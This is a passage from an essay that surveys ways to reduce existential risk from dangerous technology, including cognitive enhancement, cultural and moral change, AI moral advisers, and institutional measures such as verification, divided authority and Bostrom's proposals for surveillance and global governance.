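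That conclusion holds best where people can already build the means of destruction. If present-day engineers can build a lethal AI but not a safe one, greater ability would add little to the danger and a great deal to safety. The argument is weaker for a weapon just beyond present ability, such as the cheap recipe for mass destruction that Nielsen fears. Even if a defence is harder to find and so needs more ingenuity, that ingenuity might uncover the recipe years earlier.

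Critics often tell Benson-Tilsen that the world needs wisdom and better values instead of more IQ. He replies that wisdom and judgement are difficult cognitive tasks. Even values depend on understanding, he says, and working out how to move a whole society towards better ones takes thought. His reply has some merit, because a person who wants to help the poor but cannot follow an argument about a policy's side effects will often do harm.

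Still, the reply depends on what "intelligence" means. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen defines it to include wisdom, good judgement and empathy, though not kindness or conscientiousness, but says that in practice it means IQ, because people can only increase what they can measure. Including wisdom in the definition doesn't show that a treatment chosen for its effect on IQ would make people wiser. He grants much of this in the comments, where he guesses that wisdom and strategic competence require high cognitive capacity together with other, unknown traits, and that it takes a lot of extra IQ to make up for a lack of those traits.

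Some of his other arguments concern society as a whole. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, AI companies would find it harder to justify gambling on AI to do the same. Smarter leaders of those companies might notice the danger sooner, much as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. And if enhancement were widely available, it would strengthen the majority that restrains reckless people as well as the reckless. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the related point that drafting treaties and creating professional norms are also hard problems, and smarter people might do them better even if they never solved alignment.

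Benson-Tilsen also answers the objection that society would direct its new geniuses into dangerous research. He says that this flaw in society is itself a hard problem, and that solving it may take more brainpower. He may be right, but the same answer could be given to almost any objection, so it can't settle much. More brainpower is a good remedy only if it helps to repair the flaw faster than it makes the flaw's consequences worse.

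### What seven standard deviations would mean

Benson-Tilsen aims for many people to have cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation measures how widely a trait varies. On the usual IQ scale it is 15 points and the mean is 100, so his target is an IQ of 205. The table below shows roughly how many people would be at each level in a world of eight billion if ability follows a bell curve. The last column shows the numbers if everyone gained 10 points.

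| Standard deviations above today's mean | IQ | How rare | Expected number alive | If everyone gained 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million | 730 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 | 3.4 million |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 390 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 | 1 |

Benson-Tilsen rounds the last two rarities to one in a billion and one in a trillion. The chance that anyone at the seventh level is alive today is therefore about 1 per cent, and since a little over 100 billion people have ever been born, there has probably never been one. Raising everybody's IQ by 10 points would be a huge gain for public health and would multiply the number of people above 160 more than tenfold, but it would produce only about one person at the seventh level, the kind he wants.

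These figures measure how rare such a person would be, not what that person could do. Test makers set their scales using samples of a few thousand people, so no test could certify an IQ of 205, and ability may not follow the bell curve that far out. Benson-Tilsen thinks that the creation of AI will probably pose philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades available, so he aims beyond that population. He stops at seven because larger changes to the way humans come into being would add unnecessary risk. He doesn't derive the number from the difficulty of any particular problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call their own target of one or two steps beyond Einstein "modest", but it is modest only compared with the machines they fear.

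### The reversal test

Many people doubt that greater intelligence would do the world any good. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that some of this doubt is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. One study they cite asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Most seemed to prefer their current service simply because they already had it. Of those used to a very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, while 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep theirs, and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

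Applied to intelligence, Bostrom and Ord's test goes like this:

1. Someone judges that raising human intelligence, by safe and affordable means, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether safely lowering it would have good consequences. Almost everyone says no.
3. The objector is now committed to the view that intelligence stands at a *local optimum*, a level from which small changes in either direction make things worse.
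4. A trait that can take a wide range of values has few local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them.
5. The objector therefore owes an explanation. If none is forthcoming, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test only shifts the burden of proof, and Bostrom and Ord consider several ways of meeting it. Perhaps evolution has already found the best level. They answer that evolution favours reproduction over happiness or safety, and that it worked under constraints which have since loosened. Large brains use a lot of energy, but food is now plentiful, and caesarean sections have made large heads less dangerous at birth. Perhaps the change itself would cost too much, which may be why the United States has never fully adopted the metric system. They answer that the costs would come once and the benefits would last. (They don't think that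 every enhancement passes. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious gain.)

Bostrom and Ord also offer a Double Reversal Test. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage, but a safe gene therapy can raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would approve of the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and everyone will gradually become smarter than before. If adding more poison to prevent this seems absurd, they argue, then it would have been good to use the therapy even without the poison.

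Benson-Tilsen applies the simpler test to existential risk, though he admits that his argument is "not actually a proof". He argues that making many people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably reduce the risk.

The step about lowering intelligence is less secure here than in the original. Few people would say that a less intelligent humanity would be better off overall, but it isn't absurd to think it would have been safer, because it might never have built nuclear weapons. Someone who believes this isn't claiming that the present level of intelligence is best for safety, so the test doesn't require her to explain why it would be. Benson-Tilsen can answer that the weapons now exist, and that making the people who control them less intelligent would hardly help. This is a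 good answer for existing weapons, but not for weapons that haven't been invented yet.

Even where the test succeeds, it shows little about large or sudden changes. A diver forty metres down would be better off at the surface, but she may die if she comes up too fast. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test tends to be less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Their poisoning story involves a mild, gradual change that affects everyone, so it is a good argument for giving everyone ten extra IQ points but a much weaker one for creating a few thousand people unlike anyone who has ever lived. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden it imposes.

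Bostrom and Ord respond to worries about the risks of enhancement by pointing out that it could also have unforeseen benefits. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music. But where extinction is possible, unforeseen harms matter more than unforeseen benefits, because a society that puts off enhancement for twenty years can still have most of the benefits later, whereas extinction would rule them out permanently. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how dangerous those twenty years would be without enhancement.

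### Better foresight, faster technology

Cleverer people would probably also invent things faster, including dangerous things. Bostrom discusses this in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) maps the book's claims and counterclaims. Bostrom's general principle is to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. Cognitive enhancement is hard to place because it does both. It is one path to superintelligence, which is a reason to delay it, but it would also make people better able to solve the control problem (how to keep a superintelligent system from doing harm), which is a reason not to.

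Whether smarter researchers would find a way to control superintelligent AI before it arrives depends on how much they speed up each line of research. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace superintelligent AI is 40 years away and a reliable way of controlling it is 60 years away. If smarter researchers doubled the speed of both, AI would arrive in 20 years and control in 30, still too late. If they made AI research 1.5 times as fast and control research 2.5 times as fast, AI would arrive in about 27 years and control in 24. With these starting dates, control comes first only if enhancement speeds up control research more than 1.5 times as much as it speeds up AI research.

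Benson-Tilsen's point about single attempts is a reason to hope for this. AI developers can make progress by trial and error, but people trying to control a superintelligence would have to rely much more on foresight. No one knows how large the difference would be.

Faster progress also shortens the time the world spends exposed to existing dangers. Bostrom distinguishes *state risks*, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from *step risks*, which come with a particular transition. Nuclear war is a state risk. At Hellman's 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it is about 67 per cent over 40 years and about 76 per cent over 27. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, Bostrom judges the state risks of the world before superintelligence to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. If so, preparing well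 for superintelligence matters much more than reaching it early. Benson-Tilsen himself, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists ways enhancement might leave the world worse prepared. For example, it could especially speed up the speculative AI research that regulators find hardest to detect.

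## The case for cultural maturation without biology

The remedies described so far would change people's brains. Other writers think the brains people already have are good enough, because humans have both run slave markets and campaigned to abolish them without much genetic change. They think humanity could become fit to hold dangerous technology much as it became literate, by learning something and teaching it to its children.

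### Virtues of a civilization

Ord describes the problem as a fault in humanity's character. A typical species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 200,000. If a species' lifespan is scaled to a human life, humanity is an adolescent, a four-year election cycle lasts about four hours, and a politician who thinks three elections ahead is planning for the next half-day. Most people would call someone imprudent and impatient if she risked the rest of her life for the sake of a few hours. Ord applies both words to humanity as a whole, and calls such traits *civilizational virtues and vices*. Self-discipline is also one of the virtues, because humanity neglects risks it knows about. Others are hope and perseverance. In a passage from his book *The Precipice*, reproduced in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he writes that humanity lacks "the maturity, coordination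 and foresight" to avoid irreversible mistakes.

Ord's language makes most sense as a description of conduct, since a civilization has no mind and cannot be patient in quite the way a person can. A civilization is patient if, over time, it acts as a patient person would, even if its members are not patient themselves. Norwegians are presumably as fond of spending money as anyone else, but since 2001 a budget rule has limited what their governments spend from the country's oil fund to roughly the fund's expected return. Conversely, a country whose people worry about their grandchildren can have an impatient government if every minister expects to be out of office in three years.

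This makes the idea more useful for describing the problem than for solving it. A reckless teenager can decide alone to follow advice to be prudent, but humanity is divided among nearly two hundred governments. Because none wants to be the only one to disarm, together they could act as if they cared nothing for the future even if each cared a good deal.

Ord's own estimates, which rest on judgement, suggest how demanding the virtue would be. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 per cent in the last century and about one in six in this one. If every century were like this one, humanity would have only a 16 per cent chance of avoiding one for another thousand years, compared with about 90 per cent if every century were like the last. One prudent generation would not be enough, which is why Ord wants humanity to bring the risk down and then make commitments that keep it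 down.

### A race between power and wisdom

The cosmologist Max Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. In the past, he says, wisdom could lag behind. People invented fire alarms after fire, and seat belts and driving schools after the car. Some people died because of the delay, but humanity survived. He argues that with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI, people have to get things right the first time because they may not get another chance.

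Suppose a society needs five serious accidents with a technology before it learns to manage it. If the technology is cars, the society will survive all five. But if each accident had a 10 per cent chance of destroying the society, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving long enough to learn.

Tegmark uses "wisdom" in a broad sense. He takes his diagnosis from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, who thinks that incentives have led people into a bad *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, even though everyone would be better off if they all cooperated. Tegmark blames such situations for overfishing and global warming, among other things. He says that evolution gave people compassion, and that when more complex technology made compassion inadequate, our ancestors added peer pressure, laws and economic systems. Much of the wisdom he wants therefore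 consists of better incentives, which would work even on people whose characters had not improved, and this puts him closer to the institutional camp than his title suggests.

His essay proposes only that wisdom speed up, but wisdom could also win the race if technology slowed down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but no major laboratory did so.

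### Hostility as armour

Persson and Savulescu doubt that culture alone can widen people's sympathies enough, because human morality evolved for life in small groups. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept much of that history but draw a different conclusion. They begin with the example of the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if the young flea detects chemical traces of predators in the water. Armour uses energy and slows the flea down, so growing it helps only where there are predators.

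Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility to outsiders develops in a similar way. It protects people where strangers bring raids, disease or competition for scarce food, but it deprives them of trade, marriage partners and allies. Prehistoric people traded over long distances and married into other groups, so evolution would have favoured those who could become either hostile or open to strangers, depending on the signs of danger around them as they grew up. Buchanan and Powell first compare this capacity to a toggle and then, more accurately, to a dial, since a morality can be more or less inclusive, and can include outsiders in some respects but not others.

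If they are right, an inclusive morality is a "luxury good" that becomes widespread and stable only where people are reasonably safe, healthy and well off. It shrinks when harsh conditions return, or when people merely believe that they have returned, and some leaders have an interest in encouraging that belief.

Some of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people from societies with developed markets offered much fairer splits than people from societies without them. Buchanan and Powell infer that institutions shape how people treat strangers, though fair dealing may have come first and helped the markets grow. Buchanan and Powell also cite a correlation across cultures between infectious disease and xenophobia, but places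 with a lot of disease also tend to be poor and badly governed, so it is hard to know how much the disease itself contributes.

Buchanan and Powell admit that their evolutionary account might be wrong, but point out that their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. They need only show that human concern for outsiders can expand and contract greatly without any change in human biology, which is hard to deny given the historical record.

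### Abolition, and the way back

The British campaign against slavery is their main example of expansion. By the late eighteenth century Britain was richer and safer than ever, with a free press, many more readers, and a government that paid some attention to public opinion. The abolitionists used all of this. Freed slaves toured the country and wrote books, which made it harder to claim that Africans could not reason. Artists travelled on slave ships under false pretences and drew what they saw. Campaigners supplied clergymen with ready-made sermons.

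The dates fit the theory only roughly. Britain's slave trade was close to its peak when the campaign began in 1787, so prosperity alone had not made the British humane. Buchanan and Powell can accept this, since they say that favourable conditions make progress possible but do not guarantee it. As they would expect, the campaign stalled in the 1790s, when revolution and war with France made reform look dangerous. But Parliament banned the trade in 1807, when Napoleon controlled much of Europe, so determined people can evidently extend their sympathies even during a war, at least to people who are not the enemy.

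Animal welfare may be a better precedent for the problems of dangerous technology. Animals cannot campaign for themselves, so humans had to do it for them. People not yet born have the most to lose from an existential catastrophe, and they also need others to campaign for them.

As an example of contraction, Buchanan and Powell describe a Third Reich manual that told schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule, but only as it applied to racial comrades. The rule is one of the best-known devices for widening sympathy, and this proviso stopped it from doing so. Germany in the 1930s was among the most educated countries in the world, so education alone gives little protection. The regime used its schools, and the respect that children had for their teachers, to spread the belief that Jews were a deadly threat.

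Eugenics took hold in democracies too. Its supporters warned that people with bad genes were having too many children and that civilization would collapse unless somebody stopped them. Many compared heredity to an epidemic and argued that such an emergency could justify suspending the usual rights. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, says that partisans in modern tribal politics similarly treat each controversy as a "supreme emergency" in which ordinary moral limits no longer apply. People who argue from existential risk also claim that civilization is in danger. Unlike the eugenicists, they may well be right, but they face the same temptation to conclude that anything is permitted.

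### How catastrophe could destroy restraint

The most worrying part of the theory is what happens after a disaster. Buchanan and Powell describe how the leaders of Germany, Italy and Japan came to believe that nations were in a struggle to the death for land and resources. Acting on that belief, the three governments wrecked the international institutions that existed and so made the world more like the one they had imagined. The Allies then found it harder to keep to their own principles. Their propaganda dehumanized the enemy, and their bombers attacked whole cities.

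An engineered plague might have similar effects. Even if it killed only a few percent of people, the survivors would face disease, shortages and a strong suspicion of foreigners all at once, and Buchanan and Powell expect such conditions to bring out hostility. The survivors would still have their laboratories and nuclear weapons. Tegmark worries about accidents that leave nobody to learn from them, but even if many people survived an accident, they might learn the wrong lesson from it.

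Countries can cooperate more after a catastrophe. Within a few years of the Second World War, governments had founded the United Nations and adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and France and Germany were pooling their coal and steel. But the United States had come out of the war richer than it went in, and it helped pay for western Europe's recovery. After a catastrophe that spared no large country, there might be nobody able to do the same.

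Buchanan and Powell recommend reducing disease, poverty and insecurity where they persist, preventing their return elsewhere, and protecting the public from people who make up threats. They do not want an elite to take charge of everyone's moral progress. On their theory, ordinary public health work also shapes human character. But wider sympathies do not guarantee good judgement. A generous, tolerant society could still make a mistake like that of the Castle Bravo physicists, who knew too little about lithium.

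### What teaching and training achieve

Long historical changes are hard to attribute to any one cause. Experiments can isolate a single lesson, although they can only test small changes.

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) report what they believe is the first controlled study of whether ordinary ethics teaching changes what people do outside the classroom. They divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating meat from factory farms, discussed it for fifty minutes, and could also watch a short video. The other did the same for the ethics of giving to charity. The researchers then examined 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell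 from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other. The difference lasted at least several weeks.

Singer, who is famous for his arguments against eating meat, and Cokelet both expected to find an effect. Their co-author Schwitzgebel did not, because he had found in earlier work that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors on measures such as stealing library books and keeping in touch with their mothers.

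The results call for caution, partly because students were not allocated fully at random and all the assistants who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. The researchers had planned to measure behaviour with $10 meal vouchers, but students used only a third of them, and about 10 per cent of each group chose a meal without meat. Opinions changed more than purchases did. Of the students who had studied meat, 43 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed animals was wrong, against 29 per cent of the others. Only one student looked like a clear convert to vegetarianism. Students who read that they should give up luxuries for charity were, if anything, less inclined to do so than those who had read about meat.

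Later experiments suggest that the effect is real. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, report a fall from 51 to 42 per cent in a new set of classes. Most of the assistants in these classes had no special commitment to the cause, though purchase records were available for only 113 students. In a longer experiment, which covered more than 100,000 meals, students who learned about meat and the climate ate less meat for three years, a drop of 5.6 percentage points. A leaflet seems to do much less. *Changing Hearts and Plates* compared students given a leaflet about farm animals with students given one that did not mention diet, and found no significant lasting effect overall in more than 200,000 purchases.

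A drop of seven percentage points after about two hours of work is impressive. Small average shifts like this add up, so they help with harms to which millions of people each contribute a little. But choosing a cheese sandwich over a chicken one is a small sacrifice for a student, and nobody has shown that a seminar would make a scientist abandon a brilliant and dangerous line of research, or a president give up a military advantage.

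Researchers have had similar success in training judgement. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues gave people one session with a video or computer game that explained common errors, such as looking only for evidence that supports what one already believes. The games cut these errors by roughly a third immediately afterwards and by about a quarter two or three months later. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then gave 290 business students a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without telling them it was connected to the training. Students who had already trained were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their first impression.

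Forecasting offers a stricter test, because events show who was right. In tournaments that the American intelligence services sponsored over four years, volunteers gave probabilities for political events around the world. Organizers scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, so lower scores were better. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent each year. That might take a forecaster's average score from 0.20 to about 0.18. This is a worthwhile gain for so little training, but forecasters get plenty of practice on questions that are settled within about a year, and they can't practise this way on a technology that might destroy civilization.

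### Artificial advisers

Books and schools are tools for thinking, and some philosophers hope AI could become another. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) review proposals for AI moral advisers, which differ mainly in whether the user or the AI does the thinking.

Savulescu, the advocate of moral bioenhancement, has worked with Alberto Giubilini on one design based on the old idea of an *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, calm and consistent. Users would state their own values, and the AI would work out what those values implied in a particular case, using far more information than a person could handle. An earlier version, by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, would also monitor the user's body and surroundings and warn her, for example, that she was too tired to judge well. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers prefer a Socratic adviser, which would ask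 questions and point out weak arguments but leave the user to reach her own conclusion.

Erler and Müller compare a mere tool to a calculator, which gives people the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. The ideal-observer design could have the same limitation in ethics. Users might come to rely on it and lose the ability to judge for themselves and to notice when it was wrong. A Socratic adviser, if it worked, should leave users better at reasoning even after they switched it off, but it would be slower, and most people in a hurry would probably rather have the answer.

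The ideal-observer design has a further weakness as protection against catastrophe, because it begins from the user's own values. Such an adviser would help a member of Aum Shinrikyo serve the sect more consistently, unless the adviser's makers had built in limits. Everyone would then depend on the makers to choose those limits. Erler and Müller warn that a company could design an adviser to steer users towards whatever suited the company or its business partners. They suggest certifying advisers, as Norway has begun to do with automated financial advice, and requiring them to give detailed reasons for each recommendation.

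Language models have made some of this testable. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had small groups in Britain discuss divisive political questions. A language model drafted a statement that the group might endorse and revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate moral advice without telling them where it came from. They rated advice from GPT-4o, a model now well out of date, slightly higher than advice from a *New York Times* ethics column. This shows that people like the advice, but not that it makes them behave better.

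In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and hundreds of political issues. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. An AI adviser that can talk people out of a prejudice can presumably also talk them into one, which would make it useful to the demagogues who worry Buchanan and Powell.

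### How fast a culture can change

Culture has a clear advantage over genetic methods because it can change the minds of adults already in office. But most of the famous moral changes took decades, while some dangerous technologies went from discovery to use within a few years.

| Change | Began | Arrived | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain bans its slave trade | Abolition society founded, 1787 | Act of Parliament, 1807 | 20 |
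| Slaves in most British colonies become free | Same society, 1787 | End of forced "apprenticeship", 1838 | 51 |
| American women win the vote nationally | Seneca Falls convention, 1848 | Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | 72 |
| Nuclear weapons | Discovery of fission, 1938 | Hiroshima, 1945 | 7 |
| Gene-edited babies | CRISPR editing method, 2012 | First births, 2018 | 6 |
| Chat assistants | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | An estimated 100 million users, early 2023 | Under 1 |

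The comparison slightly favours technology, because a campaign has to persuade a majority, while an invention needs only a few enthusiasts. Some inventions, including nuclear weapons, have also spread slowly. Moral opinion can also change quickly. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 60 per cent in 2015. But attitudes can outlast the conditions that produced them. Buchanan and Powell cite the theory that the American South's culture of honour came from herders who had to defend their animals where there was no law. That culture persisted long after herding had become rare and most Southerners had police.

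In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone call the lag between technology and its governance the *pacing problem*. Developers know more about their products than officials do, pay better salaries, and lobby to keep rules that suit them. A technology's effects are also hard to predict while it is still easy to control, and by the time they are obvious, the technology may be hard to change. Clarke and Whittlestone expect the lag to grow if AI speeds up science.

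If Amodei's forecast that powerful AI is one or two years away is right, people would have to face it with roughly the culture they have now. Even the change in opinion on same-sex marriage took nineteen years. A cultural campaign that began today might still help with technologies invented in the 2040s, when the first children of any genetic programme would only just be growing up.

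## The case for institutions that work with people as they are

A microwave oven switches off when someone opens the door, so its designers did not have to make cooks more careful. People who favour institutions want to make dangerous technology safer in a similar way, by arranging laws, offices, inspections and markets so that safe conduct is the easiest choice for flawed people, or the only one. A new rule can also change behaviour within months, while most of the great moral campaigns took decades.

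### Madison's rival ambitions

The classic statement of this view is *The Federalist 51*, which James Madison wrote in February 1788 during the campaign to ratify the American constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed authorship, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) Madison asked how to stop one branch of a government from taking over the powers of the others. He wanted to give the people in each branch the legal means and a personal motive to resist the rest. Even a politician who cared only about his own importance would then defend the rights of his office. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", Madison wrote, and he described the general policy as supplying "by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives".

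He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he favoured splitting it into two houses elected in different ways. The federal and state governments would restrain each other. In a large country with many interests and sects, no single group could easily form a majority and oppress everyone else.

Madison also wrote that the founders of a government must first enable it to control the governed, and then oblige it to control itself. Every plan to control dangerous technology faces the same difficulty, because an authority strong enough to stop every bioterrorist could itself do a great deal of harm.

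### Shared canals and fisheries

Two centuries later the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share something they could easily ruin, such as a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal. Standard theory predicted that they would overuse it unless a government or a private owner took charge. Ostrom and her colleagues found many groups that had managed well for a long time by making their own rules. She tried to identify the particular rules that led to success, but gave up because they varied so much from place to place. The successful groups did share some broader features, which she called design principles:

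- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to their benefits.
- Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves, or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognizes the users' right to make rules.
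- If the resource belongs to a larger system, local groups operate within larger ones.

Ostrom also ran experiments in which eight people could each invest tokens in a shared pool. The group would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total, but game theory predicted that selfish players would invest 64. Groups that could not communicate invested even more. Groups that could talk face to face earned much more, although nothing forced their members to keep their promises. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own fines did best, earning about 90 per cent of the maximum.

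These principles apply best to Type-2b vulnerabilities, in which many people each do a little harm. Farmers on a canal can see who took too much water, and they can survive a bad season while they improve the rules. But a small penalty for a first offence is inadequate if that offence is releasing a virus that kills millions. The principle about monitors may still help in such cases, because a laboratory's staff are more likely than officials in a distant ministry to notice a colleague doing something strange.

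### Changing the payoffs

Suppose two rival states have agreed not to build a weapon. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 8 | 1 |
| Cheat, with no inspection | 10 | 3 |
| Cheat, with inspection and a penalty | 7 | 0 |

Without inspection, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get 3 each, though they could have had 8 each by keeping the agreement. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheats, and a state that is caught loses 6. Cheating then brings an average loss of 3, which is enough to make keeping the agreement the better choice, whatever the other state does. Both states get 8 without either government becoming kinder.

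In this example cheating brings a gain of 2, so the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty must exceed 2 to deter it. If inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 20. As Bostrom points out, no penalty would stop the apocalyptic residual, even if every attacker were certain to be caught. Penalties also fail against a state whose new weapon would let it defeat everyone who might punish it.

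### Verification

Inspectors make penalties credible, and they reassure a state that is willing to keep an agreement if it can be sure its rival is doing the same. But they have to detect a secret project before it is finished. If they have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a project each month, they have a 93 per cent chance of detecting one that takes a year and only a 20 per cent chance of detecting one that takes a month.

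How well inspection can work therefore depends heavily on the technology. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, so inspectors can look for the plants that make them. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, a bomb can be made from common materials such as batteries and glass, so inspectors would have to look for those instead.

### Divided authority

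In an American missile crew, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, at positions too far apart for one person to reach both. If one officer in a thousand would launch without orders, and the two officers decide independently, only one pair in a million would do it. (The rule applies to the people who carry out the order. A president can give the order alone.)

When anyone can act alone, the risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have the technology. If a thousand people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them will is 63 per cent. They need not be malicious. Scientists with the same good aims will still disagree about whether to publish a dangerous result, and if there are enough of them, one will probably decide to publish. Bostrom calls this version of the problem the "unilateralist's curse". Requiring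 several people to agree therefore protects against bad judgement as well as bad motives.

Dividing control among several key-holders works only if they are really independent. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

### Control of materials and knowledge

Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Honest biologists would still get their DNA, but someone planning an attack would have to order from a company that checks its customers. Governments could also require background checks for the staff of some laboratories. Bostrom thinks such screening could help most in a new technology's first few years, while it still requires rare skills and equipment.

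Knowledge is harder to control. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade a few colleagues not to publish anything that might lead to it. Bostrom points out that they had little reason to listen unless he explained why, but explaining it spread the idea. Other people would probably have discovered it anyway. Secrecy also protects officials from criticism, as Howard Morland argued when he published hydrogen bomb secrets in the American magazine *The Progressive* in 1979.

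### Liability and taxes

Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it, which gives companies a selfish reason to be careful. Nielsen argues that markets undersupply safety because it is roughly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay. He suggests, among other measures, taxing AI companies for the harm their products do to others, including through models they have released for anyone to use. He also raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax. It would be hard to set, partly because the same models may do a lot of good for people who pay nothing.

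Ordinary liability works badly for catastrophes. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only 1 per cent of it, so its owners have little reason to worry about the rest. If the disaster destroys civilization, there will be no courts to award damages. A tax or compulsory insurance would collect money before any disaster, but someone would have to estimate the risk.

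### Putting protective technologies first

Bostrom argues for developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, a principle he calls *differential technological development*. Even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, it matters whether the vaccine comes before or after the engineered virus. Bostrom would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. He would encourage better air filters and better ways of detecting outbreaks and secret weapons programmes.

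The principle makes sense only if some balls in Bostrom's urn of inventions are at least partly predictable. He adds that the balls may have textures that hint at their colours, and that elastic bands may join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. He admits that the method mainly buys time, and it cannot solve a problem where defence remains much harder than attack.

Nielsen complains that nobody has worked out how to make markets reward this ordering, and he does not want safety to depend on altruism alone. He is also uneasy about answering every technological danger with more technology, because this gives more power to the people who build it.

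### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Most of these measures work only against particular dangers. Nobody knows what the next dangerous invention will be, so Bostrom looks for general protection. He finds it in two capacities that are missing from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition: *preventive policing* of individuals and small groups, and *global governance* of states. Both would have to be extremely reliable.

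| Vulnerability | Extremely effective preventive policing | Strong global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1: mass destruction becomes easy | Essential | Needed if some states will not police their own people |
| Type-2a: powerful states gain from striking | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b: many small harms add up | Usually unnecessary, since polluters can be punished later | Needed to make every state take part |
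| Type-0: a hidden flaw | Little help | Could impose caution, but would not reveal the flaw |

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a pendant with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the system cost $140 per person per year, the total would be about a trillion dollars, which he puts at less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

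Such a system would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose 8,000 people worldwide are planning mass murder. If the system caught all of them but flagged one innocent person in every 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up that many innocent people for each plotter.

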